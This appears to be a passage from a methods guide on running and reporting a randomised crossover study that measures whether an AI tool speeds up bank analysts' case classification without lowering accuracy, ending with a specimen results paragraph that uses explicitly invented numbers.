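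Each case has a two-hour limit, long enough that analysts should rarely reach it. Johnson and colleagues allowed 15 minutes for five warnings and collected only 124 of a possible 240 decisions. If the bank's analysts leave six of the 240 unaided cases unfinished, the researchers record two hours for each and repeat the analysis with four hours. The estimated time saving would rise from 26% to 27%, so the unfinished cases would matter little.

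Analysts may ignore the AI on some cases. The main result still includes those cases, but a second calculation can estimate the time saved when analysts use the tool. If providing the AI saves 4 minutes per case on average and analysts open its report for 80% of cases, it saves about 5 minutes on each case where they open it (4 ÷ 0.8). This assumes that the tool has no effect on the other cases. Ni and colleagues checked a similar assumption and found that staff who had access to an assistant but never used it worked at about the same speed as the control group.

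### What to settle in advance

Before the first measured case, the researchers write down and date:

- the version and settings of the AI tool, which must not change during the study
- the case sets, correct answers and planted errors
- the length of the run-in, the rule for pauses and the two-hour limit
- the model, the jackknife method and the figure they will use as the headline
- the largest fall in accuracy the bank would accept, here 5 percentage points
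- how they will treat refusals, dropouts and unfinished cases

They also block other AI tools during unaided sessions and check the logs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists unsanctioned AI use in the control condition as a threat to studies like this one. It also sets a stricter significance threshold for new causal claims, 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. At that threshold, the bank's study could reliably detect only reductions of about 30% or more, even by the optimistic normal calculation. A bank deciding whether to buy one tool can reasonably use the ordinary 95% interval, as long as it considers the whole interval when it decides.

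### A specimen results paragraph

With invented results, the researchers might write:

> Twelve analysts at one bank each classified 40 closed cases, 20 with the AI tool and 20 without it. None of the bank's analysts declined to take part. Processing time was 26% lower with the tool (geometric mean ratio 0.74; 95% jackknife-*t* interval 8% to 40% lower). If the carryovers in the two orders differed by as much as 0.10 on the log scale, the interval would widen to 3% to 43% lower. Analysts knew which condition they were in, so the estimate includes any effect of knowing. The saving showed no clear trend over the four sessions, but the data are too imprecise to show that it had stabilised. Analysts classified 213 of 240 cases correctly with the tool and 216 of 240 without it. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 7 percentage points lower with the tool to 4 points higher, so the study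 does not rule out a fall larger than the 5-point margin. When the tool's report contained a planted error, analysts were correct in 29 of 48 decisions, compared with 38 of 48 on the same cases without the tool. This suggests automation bias, but the 95% interval, from 40 points lower to 2 points higher, includes zero. These results apply to one version of the tool, used on closed cases by analysts with about five hours' experience of it before timing began.
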